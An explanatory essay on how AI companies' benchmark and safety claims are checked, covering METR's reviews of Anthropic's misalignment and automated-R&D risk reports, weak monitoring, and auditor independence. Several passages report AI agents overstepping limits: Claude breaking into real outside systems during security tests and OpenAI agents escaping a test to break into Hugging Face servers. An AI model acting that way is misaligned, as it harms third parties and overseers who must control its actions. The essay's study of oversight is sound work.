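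A company and a tester can get different scores for the same model without either being wrong, because the score also depends on how long the model may think and on the software that runs it. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives a standard-setup score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who saw only the 100% and the 79% would put OpenAI's model 21 points ahead, when on the standard setup it was almost nine points behind. ARC Prize had verified the 100%, so a rerun would not have exposed anything false, and readers would still have needed to know which setup produced each score.

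In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and advertised its second place on the LMArena leaderboard. LMArena ranks models by having visitors ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But the voters had judged an "experimental" version, tuned for conversation, that Meta did not release. Meta mentioned this only in small print. Users soon noticed that the two versions wrote differently. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, said Meta should have been clearer, and added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

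This was a split view, because the public got a different model from the one the voters had checked. It lasted only days because anyone could download the released version and compare. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Exposure seems to have hurt the people responsible. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little, and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

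*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, but a company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result will tend to look better than it is, even if it fakes nothing. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each one's score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

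Independent testers may also depend on the companies they test. In late 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, but said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. It added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back for its own tests.

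When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from using more computing power or a different selection of problems. ARC Prize also reported that the released o3 was not the model it had tested in December. So the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But rerunning the test can't show whether OpenAI kept its promise not to train on them, because that depends on what the company did internally.

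### What safety evaluators get to see

METR, a non-profit, assesses the risks of advanced AI models. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days of access. Anthropic didn't pay for either evaluation, but it could edit METR's draft summaries before METR signed off on the final text.

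A careful reader can find mistakes even in evidence that the company has selected. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from an internal survey, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

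Anthropic's next report, published in August, covered *misalignment*, the danger that its models might pursue aims of their own in high-stakes work. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out any part of it, but did neither.

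Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited capability gets weaker as models improve.

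The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who checked only the published report, however carefully, would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

The same thing happened with a different claim in November. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that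 those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had far more access this time. Between August and October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that the redactions had affected its findings and roughly what they covered. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because a faster race could be dangerous, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would give the same one. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

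The public therefore has to trust METR much as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. It would help a little if a company published a hash of its private report on the day an evaluator read it. A court or regulator that obtained the report years later could then confirm that nobody had changed it.

### What happens inside the company

Some facts become public only because the company discloses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August report. For eleven months, Anthropic had run contractors' chats with its models without the filters meant to keep people from getting help with biological weapons. Someone testing the public version of Claude would have found the filters working.

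Even the company may not know everything that has happened on its own systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, by searching about 141,000 transcripts, it had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real outside systems during security tests. The following month, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR noticed some that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside check had therefore improved the evidence before METR read any of it.

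In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). According to the article's headline, Anthropic can't veto publication of the evaluators' risk analysis. The access should make it harder for Anthropic to show them a tidier version of events, because they can look around without asking for each document.

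### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who can read everything still needs staff to tell her which of several hundred million transcripts matter. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers' letter said that Balesni, who worked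 with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has said publicly what information was involved. A company that lets evaluators in needs rules about what staff may share with them, and someone may have broken those rules. Either way, other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs, at least one apparently over contact with an evaluator, and they don't know what staff were allowed to share. The cautious response is to answer only the questions METR asks. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

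California's AI safety law protects some employees who report serious dangers, but only if they go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't mention private evaluators such as METR.

### What a false claim can cost

Whoever catches a company in a false statement needs an enforcer. Several now exist, with very different powers.

In the newest US arrangement, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies later agreed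 to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about how well they follow their plans, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

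Published plans do give outsiders something to check. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't required in this case. The group could make its accusation without access to OpenAI's computers by comparing the plan with what OpenAI had published about the model.

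The European Union's AI Act sets rules for *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

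| Enforcer | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|
| The White House, under the accord | No stated penalty |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Investors, through the courts | Their losses, if the statement misled them about something important |

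Suppose a false safety claim lets a company sell a model sooner and earn an extra $100 million before anyone finds out. A single $1 million penalty can't deter the company, even if exposure is certain. If the company has a turnover of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, and by the break-even formula a 7% chance of paying it would be enough to deter it. However, regulators seldom start at the maximum.

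Investors may become more important as AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing by late October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Under US law, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue over an important false statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. However, courts treat facts and opinions differently. A log can disprove a factual claim such as "We filtered every exchange," but "Catastrophic risk is low" is an opinion, and to win, an investor would usually have to show that the company didn't believe it or had left out something that undermined it. Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by making vaguer claims, which is also how the Italian politicians responded to a fact-check.

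### Whether a few expert auditors are enough

A few dozen capable people could audit all six companies that signed the accord, which is much easier than checking every answer the companies' chatbots give. The auditors would also return to the same companies repeatedly. METR published at least nine assessments that involved Anthropic between its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and November 2026. An evaluator with that much experience can tell when an argument has changed or an awkward number has disappeared. One evaluator can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

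AI companies have valuable reputations, which gives them a reason to avoid being caught making false claims. And METR didn't lose its access to Anthropic after calling the company's evidence inadequate in May. By August, it had more access than ever.

But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in May, October and November, while criticising the evidence. Nobody knows what would happen if METR said that a model Anthropic was about to sell was too dangerous to release. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it can't be one, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He notes that a financial auditor who had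 lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

The strongest of these objections concerns authority. METR took no payment for its evaluations of Claude, so the usual worry about an auditor's fees doesn't apply, but the need for access can influence an evaluator in much the same way. The company can decide not to renew access, and without it an evaluator has little to evaluate.

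Financial auditing shows the risk of relying on a checker's concern for its reputation. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits, and Andersen itself collapsed soon after. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to protect its reputation. But the partners who handled Enron's account had much more to lose by upsetting the client.

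Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, required independent board members to hire them, and created a public body to inspect their work. The White House accord includes a board committee but no comparable limit on consulting or public inspection body. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who may audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's firm sells this kind of audit and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but she is right about what the accord lacks.

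AVERI, a research institute founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed a way to make audits easier to compare. Its 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's short evaluations with limited access. The highest involves continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. If audits were labeled with their level, readers could distinguish ten days of testing from six people working inside the company, though both count as "independent evaluation" today.

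The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment they ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. Half the plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

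Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. The new auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show which one mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model is misaligned. But most of the reform needs no new science. Under the accord, each AI company will choose its own auditor. A regulator or an industry fund could instead collect the fees, assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat part of the work.
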